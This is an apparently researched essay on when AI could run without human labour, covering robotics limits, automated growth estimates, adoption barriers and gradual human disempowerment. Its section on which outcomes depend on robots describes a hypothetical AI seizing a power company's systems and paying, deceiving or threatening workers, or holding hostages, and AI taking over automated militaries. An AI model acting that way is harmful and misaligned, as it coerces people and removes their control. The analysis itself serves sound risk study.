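Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. AI that met this definition, which she set out in *Self-sufficient AI* in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, would no longer need any human labour.

To do so, the AIs would have to maintain their power stations and data centres, and eventually build new ones. They would mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips, presumably with robots. They would also need to find substitutes for materials that ran out.

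Cotra's definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have let it do. If AIs could operate power stations but humans still ran them all, the AIs might not build the robots they needed before the grid failed. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence adds a more demanding milestone. Cotra defines three stages by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left it. She applies them to "AI production", which covers everything needed to make and run AI, from power stations to chip factories. The table illustrates the stages with invented figures, where people and AI together produce 100.

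| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 | 90 |
| Adequacy: AI can barely produce anything alone | 1 | 70 |
| Parity: losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | 40 | 39 |
| Supremacy: people get in the way | 101 | 2 |

Self-sufficient AI roughly corresponds to adequacy in AI production. At that stage, a strike by human workers would still be a disaster for the AIs' growth. At parity, people would still have considerable leverage, because losing their work would cut output by more than half in this example. Under AI production supremacy, a strike would *raise* output. Chess has already reached this stage, because a human partner who overrules a chess program makes it play worse.

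Cotra thinks AI that had reached supremacy in production would also beat people at practically any physical task with a measurable result, including war. By then every country would rely on an automated military, and AI could easily take over if it tried. She expects AI research to be automated first and to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. After that, most of the work would be building robots and putting AI to use in enough places. Most of her critics' objections concern this later stage.

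### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra repeats that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

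Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots are limited more by their bodies or their brains. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. This is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem, as they were for driverless cars. But she also wants to know whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million or nobody knows how.

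Lee's stronger point is that robots are much less durable than people. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He once visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements, and concluded that the robots would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. Even once a humanoid robot works, he would expect producing hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones to take 10 to 20 years.

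Workers also have tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

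Supply chains are harder for Cotra to deal with. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and fix whatever breaks at a mine in Chile. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but a person must be there for the rest. Cotra thinks a few thousand people among millions of robots might be enough to sustain an AI population. Lee doubts this and suggests it could take millions of people or far more, because the work is spread over so many places.

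Both of them accept that AI could run a society before it had adequate robots, by having people wear cameras and earpieces and telling them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and the argument that human labour gives people power depends on their willingness to refuse.

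Cotra and Lee also suggest what to measure over the next few years:

- how quickly robotic hands improve
- how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost and how often they need repairs
- how much of the physical work at the chipmaker TSMC and in power production machines already do
- how many people the current AI population needs to survive, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions

Lee pays particular attention to humanoid robots. If robotics improves quickly but companies build few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines are doing most of each job and people are still doing the rest. Cotra would care more about how much work machines take over in total. She also thinks ordinary robots might not be needed, because very advanced AI could direct laboratory work and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such machines could take decades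 to develop.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that if robots could do all physical work, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Making steel takes ore, electricity and furnaces, and making furnaces takes steel. With data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out, he can calculate how quickly the whole system could copy itself if it reinvested everything it made. As a simplified example, if $100 worth of equipment made $66 of new equipment a year and $10 worth wore out, the stock would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year. Then:

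doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate = 0.69 ÷ 0.56 = 1.2 years

Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. It would earn back its price in about six weeks of working day and night. He also includes the computers that act as the workers' brains. His longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds further costs one at a time. The table gives the doubling times implied by the growth rates in that analysis.

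| What the calculation includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

"Roughly every year" therefore describes an economy that saves all its output. If people consume some of the output, doubling takes two or three years, which would still be very fast. The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. If robots cost ten times as much and their work took ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1.

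This growth would also take time to begin. Binder estimates that if the necessary AI appeared today, electricity generation would take about four years to double. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, and factories might employ more people than before. During those years, physical workers could be in a stronger position than they are now.

The weakest assumption is full automation. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that fairly crude hands would be enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have no sense of touch. These are good replies to Lee on dexterity, but they don't show that a robot can work for years without constant repairs. The growth calculation doesn't show this either, because it assumes capable robots. An online forum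 user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, which Binder reads as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen. Trammell and Korinek (2023) do consider full automation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, and find that fully automating production would greatly speed up growth and shrink labour's share of income, though wages could rise or fall. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) expect "weak links" to restrain growth for as long as people still do some tasks.

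Binder answers that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can do it, so production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of labour. This assumes that a former accountant can get to the mine in Chile and do the work needed there. Even if she can, after those doublings people would still be indispensable, and they would also be scarce. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks before then. If he is wrong, the economy could grow many times larger while its workers kept the power to stop it.

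### Robots at work in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 5 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is about one for every thousand people of working age. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, 11% more than in 2024. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be steady growth, far slower than doubling every year. It also reports, in *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*, that sales of professional service robots rose by 24%.

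Humanoid robots are much rarer, and published counts of them differ widely. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use (*Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, The Business Times, 2026). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a worldwide figure of just over 22,000 for the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that puts China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same six months. The counts are probably based on different definitions of "humanoid".

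All of them suggest rapid growth. If companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double that every year, they will make more than 10 million in 2034. But a robot that has been built hasn't necessarily replaced anybody. The Business Times reports that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI, and that carmakers were testing only a few or a few dozen per factory. Boston Dynamics had not deployed its humanoid Atlas on a large scale by September 2026, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*.

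The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the growth came from robots that serve or guide the public, as IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports. One Chinese theme park expects to have about 1,000 of them by the end of the year. Robots from the company Galbot have begun everyday work in pharmacies, and some from AgiBot load machines and assemble products in factories. But Counterpoint says most humanoid work in manufacturing and warehouses is still at the trial stage. AgiBot says it has built 20,000 robots, though industry insiders quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) caution that mass production doesn't amount to commercial success.

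Binder notes that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes without a person steering them, after training on recordings of people controlling robots remotely. Shipment figures don't show how often a remote operator has to step in, and few companies publish failure rates. An exception is the American firm Figure, which reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in about 1,250 hours. Its target was to place over 99% of them correctly. At that pace, a 99% success rate would mean a mistake about every 80 minutes. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other part, which fits Lee's worries about hands and repairs.

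### Which outcomes depend on robots

People could suffer relative disempowerment, in which they live well but lose influence, without further progress in robotics. The port's workers may earn good money while software makes every decision except whether they come to work. They could still block decisions by striking, but only over matters important enough to strike about, and only if they could act together and the port couldn't quickly train replacements.

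Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, can't happen to everyone until robots or other machines can do the physical work, because an economy that depends on human labour has to keep its workers alive. But this protects only the people whose work is needed. If AI and specialised machines left work for one person in twenty, the other nineteen would have no labour to withhold and would depend on the state, charity or their relatives. That could happen without humanoid robots that can do everything. The people whose work is still needed may also get little more than food, as happened under slavery.

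AI that did only office work might bring in enough revenue to free a government from relying on its citizens' taxes. But to do without soldiers and police, a government would need machines that can use force. It could build those long before it had robots that could do manual jobs such as plumbing.

A sudden takeover depends on robots in another way, because an AI that openly turned against people could no longer count on hiring them. If it seized a power company's computers, it would still need repair crews to come to work. It could try to pay, deceive or threaten them. Cotra thinks AI could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical tasks. In the *Asterisk* debate, she adds that the number of people matters a great deal. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers must keep much of society cooperating, whereas one that needs a few hundred could manage with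 volunteers or hostages.

Human extinction is the only outcome that requires the AI to be fully self-sufficient first, and only if the AI wants to survive. If it weren't self-sufficient, it would be killing the people who keep its power on.

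## Adoption: what slows or forces the change

Although most office work needs no robots, AI won't take it over as soon as a good enough model is released. An insurer that wants AI to settle its claims, for example, has a lot to do first, and some of it depends on regulators, courts and customers.

### From a capable model to a lost job

For an insurer to use a model to handle claims, somebody has to build a product around it that can open a claim, check the policy and send a payment. The product needs data, which at an old insurer may be spread across scanned letters, a 1990s database and the memories of employees close to retirement. The insurer also needs legal permission. EU law, for example, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to face fully automated decisions that affect them significantly.

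Liability also affects adoption. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A firm that is liable for its AI's errors will want to know how often the AI is wrong, and so will the firm's insurers.

The insurer must also rearrange the work. If AI drafts a claim in a minute but a supervisor still signs claims off once a week, customers wait almost as long as before. Staff have to learn to supervise the AI, and both they and the customers have to trust it. Even then, jobs may disappear slowly, because firms such as Klarna often cut staff by not replacing people who leave.

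Better AI speeds up only some of the steps in adoption. Suppose the product takes 6 months, the data 12 months, getting permission 18 months, reorganizing the work 18 months and retraining 6 months.

- One after another, the steps take 60 months.
- If a better model makes the product, the data and the rearranging three times as fast, those steps take 12 months instead of 36, and the total falls to 36 months.
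- If the model made those three steps instant, permission and retraining would still take 24 months.

A firm's measured productivity can fall during this period. Suppose 100 employees process 1,000 claims a week. For two years, 20 of them work on the new system, so the firm processes only 800 claims a week. In the third year the system is ready, and 100 employees could process 1,500. Measured productivity drops by 20% and then rises to 50% above where it started. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape it makes on a graph. Part of the dip comes from how productivity is measured, because the statistics count claims but leave out the new system that the 20 employees were building.

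The firm needs all its staff during the dip. But lower costs bring in few extra insurance claims, so if the firm still gets 1,000 a week, it needs only 67 employees in the third year. A third of the jobs become unnecessary just after two years in which AI seemed to be failing.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues found a dip of this kind among American manufacturers that adopted AI, and it was worse at older firms. Their data ended in 2021, before ChatGPT. A dip doesn't prove that a rise will follow, because a firm that wastes its money on AI has the same bad figures in the first two years.

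### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects that took a long time to arrive. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion. Diffusion includes changes to organisations, laws and norms, according to the summary in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Each stage has its own speed limits, so rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't necessarily transform the wider world quickly.

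Narayanan develops the comparison with electricity in a July talk, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator without changing anything else, which didn't work. The benefits came when they put power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. These changes took 40 years, and Narayanan thinks the equivalent change for AI has barely begun, even in programming.

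He divides programmers' work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, including testing and maintenance. AI shortens the writing and debugging, but that was only about a third of the work. Even if AI made that third instant, a programmer's output would rise by at most half.

A study that Demirer, Musolff and Yang published in September 2026 fits this surprisingly well. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If a third of the work goes 2.8 times as fast and the rest stays the same, output should rise by 27%:

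1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 2.8) = 1.27

The close match is partly luck, since 180% is the study's highest figure and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Downloads didn't rise to match, so users may have got little from the extra releases.

Narayanan also mentions jobs that have survived predictions that they would disappear. There are more radiologists than there were ten years ago, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected them to be nearly extinct within five years. The number of translators has stayed about the same, although AI translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. The appliance maker's translator may therefore be less typical than she seems, though the number of translators can stay the same while their pay falls and their work shifts from translating to proofreading. His example of bank tellers is weaker, because American banks have cut many of those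 jobs since about 2010, as customers moved online. Before that, cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers.

### How their view has changed

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Narayanan is more careful in his AI as Normal Technology talk, where he says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that builds its own successors. He takes this possibility seriously but doesn't think it would suddenly put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles to adoption are outside the laboratory. For example, a medical treatment may still need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials.

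In *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan also separated their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. Employers have to reorganise before they benefit from AI, but attackers don't, so slow adoption doesn't protect against attacks.

Narayanan also accepts in the talk that AGI is already here in one sense, because today's AI could eventually do a great deal of economically valuable work. He thinks firms and regulators would gradually remove the obstacles over a couple of decades even if the models never improved. This matters more for gradual disempowerment than his earlier statement, because if he is right, AI may already be capable enough for much of the change, and most of the remaining work is the slow process of fitting it into organisations.

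Even a change that takes thirty years can end badly. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to brain power, and asks what they will turn to when machines replace brain power too. Narayanan answers that people will control the machines, as a crane operator controls a crane, and will spend less time producing things and more time deciding what to produce and judging the results.

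Narayanan partly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks that if AI owned and ran companies, and hired and fired people, the consequences for human dignity and democracy would be catastrophic even if the AI were aligned. But he thinks people can refuse to give AI this role, with a lot of hard political work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think that those who refuse will lose to those who don't.

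The argument that adoption will take decades is also mainly about organisations. A teenager can start using an AI companion in a minute, without retraining anyone or getting a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers. AI's influence on culture and private life could therefore grow much faster than its share of paid work.

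### What the adoption figures measure

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use it by early 2031. But the survey counts a plumber who uses a chatbot to write emails the same as a bank whose AI approves loans, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does and doesn't measure who makes the decisions at all.

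Surveys of employees give higher numbers. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* reports that 38% of employees told Gallup in late 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, about the same share as three months earlier. Large firms probably explain part of the gap, because they employ many people but are a tiny share of all firms. Daily use is much rarer. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 14% of workers used generative AI every day and 6% used agents.

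Agents are spreading faster among large firms. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. In an earlier survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which Deccan Herald also cites, 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment. These results fit the early dip of a productivity J-curve, but they also fit firms spending money on something that doesn't work very well. Both surveys rely on managers' reports about their own firms, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI.

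Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that AI was spreading "surprisingly slow". A few firms have moved much faster than average, including Klarna and the software company that He and colleagues studied. These two cases suggest that a determined manager can get through the early steps in months, although Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that both firms are early adopters that chose easy work.

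None of these surveys would detect a loss of human influence. A firm can use AI in every department while people still make all its important decisions, and another might use only one AI system but let it decide whom to hire. To tell them apart, a survey would have to ask which decisions people still review before AI carries them out, and whether the firm could go back to making those decisions without AI.

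### Four reasons to adopt AI anyway

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives that could push firms past these obstacles.

The first is competitive pressure. They expect that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, supplies and the use of resources, and that firms which insist on close human oversight will then fall behind. The strength of this pressure depends partly on profit margins. A supermarket that keeps $2 of every $100 in sales would lose money if it matched the prices of a rival whose AI cuts costs by 3%, while a watchmaker that keeps $30 can ignore such a rival for years.

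Second, a firm can copy an AI system for far less than it costs to train a person, run it day and night in any country, and update every copy at once. Firms that rely on AI can therefore grow faster, which gives investors a reason to prefer them. Easy copying weakens the comparison with factories a little, since each factory owner had to buy new machines and wire the building. But the insurer's rearranged claims department is harder to copy than its software, because a competitor with different forms, staff and habits has to work out much of the new arrangement for itself.

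Third, regulation may lag behind AI, which speeds up adoption in some industries. Employers must pay taxes and meet standards that apply only to human workers, and inspectors who know how to check a workplace may not know how to check an opaque AI system. In medicine and law, however, existing rules often favour people and slow adoption, and Narayanan lists them among the barriers to AI.

The fourth incentive is anticipatory disinvestment, the early loss of training that could leave the appliance maker without a translator. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as self-reinforcing, because employers who run short of experts have to use AI even if experts would have done better.

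Some data on young workers fit this pattern. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Employers may be using AI for work that beginners used to do, or hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve.

Remote work may instead explain the pattern, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners are harder to train when their experienced colleagues aren't in the office. But the first version of the study, from 2025, found a similar pattern when it left out jobs suited to remote work. Employment figures also can't show whether these young people will have less influence as adults. They may find equally good careers elsewhere, though a profession that trains too few beginners will later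 be short of people who can judge the AI's work.

### Slow organisations and new firms

Competition is weak in a large part of the economy. A benefits office has no rivals and won't go bankrupt if it processes applications slowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push governments to adopt AI, much as competition pushes firms. That seems plausible for armies and intelligence services, but keeping human planners in a parks department won't leave a country open to attack. A tight budget is more likely to make that department use AI.

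In licensed professions, the law reserves certain acts for people. A hospital can't let AI sign a prescription if only a doctor may do so. But licensing rules restrict who may sign more than who may do the work beforehand. If AI prepares the prescriptions and one doctor signs as many as ten used to write, the other nine may lose their work without any change in the law, and the one who signs may have too little time to look for mistakes.

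Monopolies can also delay adopting AI without penalty. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." They still have a reason to adopt it. A water company that saves $5 million with AI keeps the money unless a regulator makes it cut prices.

Where anyone can enter the market, AI could spread even if slow firms don't change, because new firms could replace them. A new insurer that used AI from the start would have no old database to clean up and no claims department to reorganize. If it started with 1% of the market and doubled its share every year, it would have half the market in under six years. If its share grew by 40% a year, that would take nearly twelve. Either would be quicker than the 40 years that factories took.

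The new insurer would still need a licence, capital, reinsurance and customers who trust it with their homes. New firms can probably grow fastest in software, translation or advertising, where a customer risks little by trying one, and slowest in hospitals, banks and power grids. The law also limits how far such a firm could do without people. British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. Even if that director only signs what the AI prepares, the state can hold her responsible, and she has a way to stop the firm.

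### How far could the public stop it?

The four incentives mostly explain why employers would want AI, and the people they employ may object. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out opposition applies here, and he describes several social mechanisms that could redirect the process:

- *Interpretation.* People act on what they believe about AI. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound.
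- *Mobilisation.* Workers who lose from AI may organise against it, while people whose jobs depend on AI organise in its defence.
- *Lock-in.* Early choices are hard to reverse. An 1846 law settled a dispute over the width of Britain's railway tracks, and today's choices between open and closed AI models may last in a similar way.
- *Divergence.* The United States, the EU and China have different institutions, so AI will spread at different speeds. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect.
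- *Attachment and reactance.* Some people will bond with AI companions. Others will feel that AI threatens their freedom, and will fight to get it back.

Together these could produce what he calls a "social singularity", the point at which people's response to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to change how developers build it or how society uses it. This could happen before any breakthrough in AI, and might even prevent one.

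Such a movement could draw on existing public distrust of AI. The financial historian William Quinn told Deccan Herald that he couldn't remember a boom that met with so much active hostility. In a YouGov survey that the paper cites, more than a third of respondents worried that AI would end human life. But people can dislike a technology and still use it, as many do with social media.

Workers' resistance to automation has had mixed results. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the government responded with soldiers and the death penalty, and the mechanisation of weaving continued. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s had somewhat more success, because farmers in some areas went without the machines for years. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička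 points out that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

Opposition raises how capable AI must be before organizations adopt it. Suppose a bus company could save 2% of its revenue each year by replacing its dispatchers with AI. A strike that stopped the buses for a week would wipe out the first year's savings. If AI could do enough of the company's work to save 30%, the strike would have to last almost 16 weeks to wipe out the first year's savings.

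Whole countries face a similar choice. Suppose two countries start with equally large economies, and one restricts AI and grows by 2% a year while its neighbour grows by 3%. After 30 years, the country that restricted AI would be about a quarter poorer than its neighbour, which many voters might accept. But if AI let the neighbour grow by 12% a year, the neighbour's economy would end up more than 16 times as large as that of the country that held back, which would then struggle to defend itself or to stop its young people from leaving. A single country could therefore succeed in resisting moderately capable AI, but it might fail to resist AI that automates nearly everything unless other countries agreed to the same limits.

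Jedlička's paper makes a smooth decline less plausible, but he doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades, and gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. He also gives no method for working out when each of his mechanisms would become decisive.

Timing is a problem for any such movement, because workers have the most power to resist while employers still need them, and at that stage few people have lost much. Slow adoption gives workers more time to organise but fewer events that would bring them together. The Luddites could see the machines that were taking their work, whereas a graduate who would have become a claims clerk only finds fewer jobs advertised, and may blame the economy.

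## From losing work to losing control

The graduate who can't find a job as a claims clerk can still vote, buy shares and complain to her representative. AI only had to be competitive to take the job, meaning that it does acceptable work at a lower total cost than a person. Splitting the slow route into four stages makes it easier to judge whether competitive AI could also lead people to lose control of their society.

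| Stage | Least capable AI that could bring it about | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces some work | Cheaper than a person at particular tasks, including the cost of checking | Employers separate those tasks from the rest |
| People's relative influence shrinks | Competitive across much of office work, including some management | People let AI make decisions, and workers lose their bargaining power |
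| The loss becomes irreversible | Usually far better than people at work they can't do without, or able to replace police and soldiers | Nobody restores human control while it is still affordable |
| Basic needs are threatened | Able, with machines, to do nearly all work, including physical work | AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and no government steps in |

Nobody has measured these thresholds, so the second column is only an estimate. Kulveit and colleagues list finding tipping points as an open research question.

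The stages don't have to come in this order. In a country without unemployment benefits, a family can go hungry as soon as AI takes its only wage, whereas the last row describes a threat to nearly everyone. People can also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* considers teams of people and AI whose output doesn't reflect their human members' values. If such teams outcompete people working alone, an increasing amount of important work will go against what people value, even though people still do part of it.

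The third stage matters most because until then people can still change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority could outlast real influence, so a parliament might keep all its legal powers after losing any realistic way to use them.

### The AI that *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes

The subtitle of Kulveit and colleagues' paper refers to "incremental AI development", and its conclusion states that people could lose their influence without "any single transformative advance in AI capabilities". That sounds as if modest AI would be enough. But "incremental" describes how AI improves, not where it stops, and many small improvements can add up to an enormous one. The later parts of the paper assume a great deal:

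- *Work*: AI can do virtually any cognitive task more efficiently than people.
- *Oversight*: AI works too fast, on too large a scale and in too complex a way for people to supervise. Financial markets may move too quickly for people to take part.
- *Culture*: AI can replace human thought in every role it plays in culture, and may eventually produce works that people can't understand.
- *The state*: AI provides most economic value and runs most of the government. It can predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on officials.

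Some loss of control depends more on AI's speed and numbers than on its intelligence. On 6 May 2010, fairly simple trading programs helped cut the value of American shares by nearly $1 trillion within minutes. Prices mostly recovered the same day, but regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. A thousand mediocre AI systems doing clerical work can also write more than anyone has time to read. But writing laws that a good lawyer couldn't understand after a year of study would probably take much more capable AI.

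The paper's summary gives the clearest statement of the requirement, describing machine alternatives that are more competitive than people "in almost all societal functions". AI must therefore be good enough at nearly everything, though it doesn't have to be brilliant at any one thing. Many people would call that AGI, and the system that drafts insurance claims falls far short of it.

Jedlička points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped at AI that can draft claims and translate manuals, organisations would still spend years putting it to use, and some people would lose influence. But the AI described later in the paper would never be built.

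### Who would own the machines

Tom Davidson, who defended handing some decisions to well-aligned AI, also doubts that people would lose economic power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI did all the work, the income now paid as wages would go to the people who own the computers, factories and land. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep making more of them until the wages barely covered their running costs, leaving the systems nothing to save. If the AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

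The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people in this position to the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and control of the government, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. He gives five reasons why owning capital may not keep people in control:

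- *New kinds of capital.* Factories and railways overtook farmland. Today's owners may not own whatever matters most next.
- *No way to own a bit of everything.* Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones.
- *Leaks.* To keep every gain, owners would have to charge each AI agent the most it could pay, and they won't understand a new kind of business well enough to do that.
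- *Dilution.* Even a small leak compounds as the economy grows.
- *Weak control.* Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and have more reason to concentrate on it.

How much dilution matters depends on the size of the leak. Suppose that people start with all the capital and keep a share *c* of the new wealth it produces, while AI agents keep the rest and reinvest it. Each time the economy doubles, people's share of all capital is multiplied by (1 + c) ÷ 2:

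people's share after n doublings = ((1 + c) ÷ 2)ⁿ

| Share of new wealth that people keep | People's share of all capital after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 6% |

After ten doublings the economy is about a thousand times as large. Any leak eventually dilutes the original owners, as Millidge says, but a 1% leak would take 138 doublings to halve their share. He thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value, which would make the last row the relevant one, but the newcomers who capture the rest are also people.

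AI agents must be able to own capital, at least in practice, before people can gradually lose all of it. Most of Millidge's argument therefore assumes autonomous agents that trade, save and invest for themselves over many years, which requires much more capability than competing with people at office work. He sees little economic incentive to build such agents. One reader who replied to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one who can't.

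Millidge's last reason is that owning a company doesn't guarantee control over it. A pension fund that owns 1% of a company can vote at the annual meeting, but it has little influence over what the managers do day to day. If AI did the managing, shareholders could lose control of the company while still owning all of it. Millidge therefore thinks the practical point of no return might come long before AI owned more than people did.

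Another reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. Many of them probably are, but they no longer run their countries, so they are a good example of relative disempowerment. A third reader argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if alignment were solved at a competitive price. In the aristocrats' case, this would be like having a share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, equal to their share of the capital. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly imagines that everybody has an equally good AI investment adviser, earns the same return and so keeps the same share of the world's wealth. Both arguments require AI that is loyal as well as highly capable.

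People also need to be able to invest in AI companies to share in their returns. Replying to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf, a colleague noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Someone answered that the same rules exclude AI at least as firmly, so they favour rich people over poor people rather than AI over people. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell, gives xAI as an example of this inequality, since the sultan of Oman could buy its shares when an American saving for retirement couldn't. Trammell thinks a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

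### Whether governments could share the income

Kulveit objects that taxing AI would make people depend more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why, since property and wages already depend on the state. A colleague replied that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might. People without wages would be in the pensioner's position all their lives. This reply requires only that AI has taken most paid work, whether or not any AI has goals of its own.

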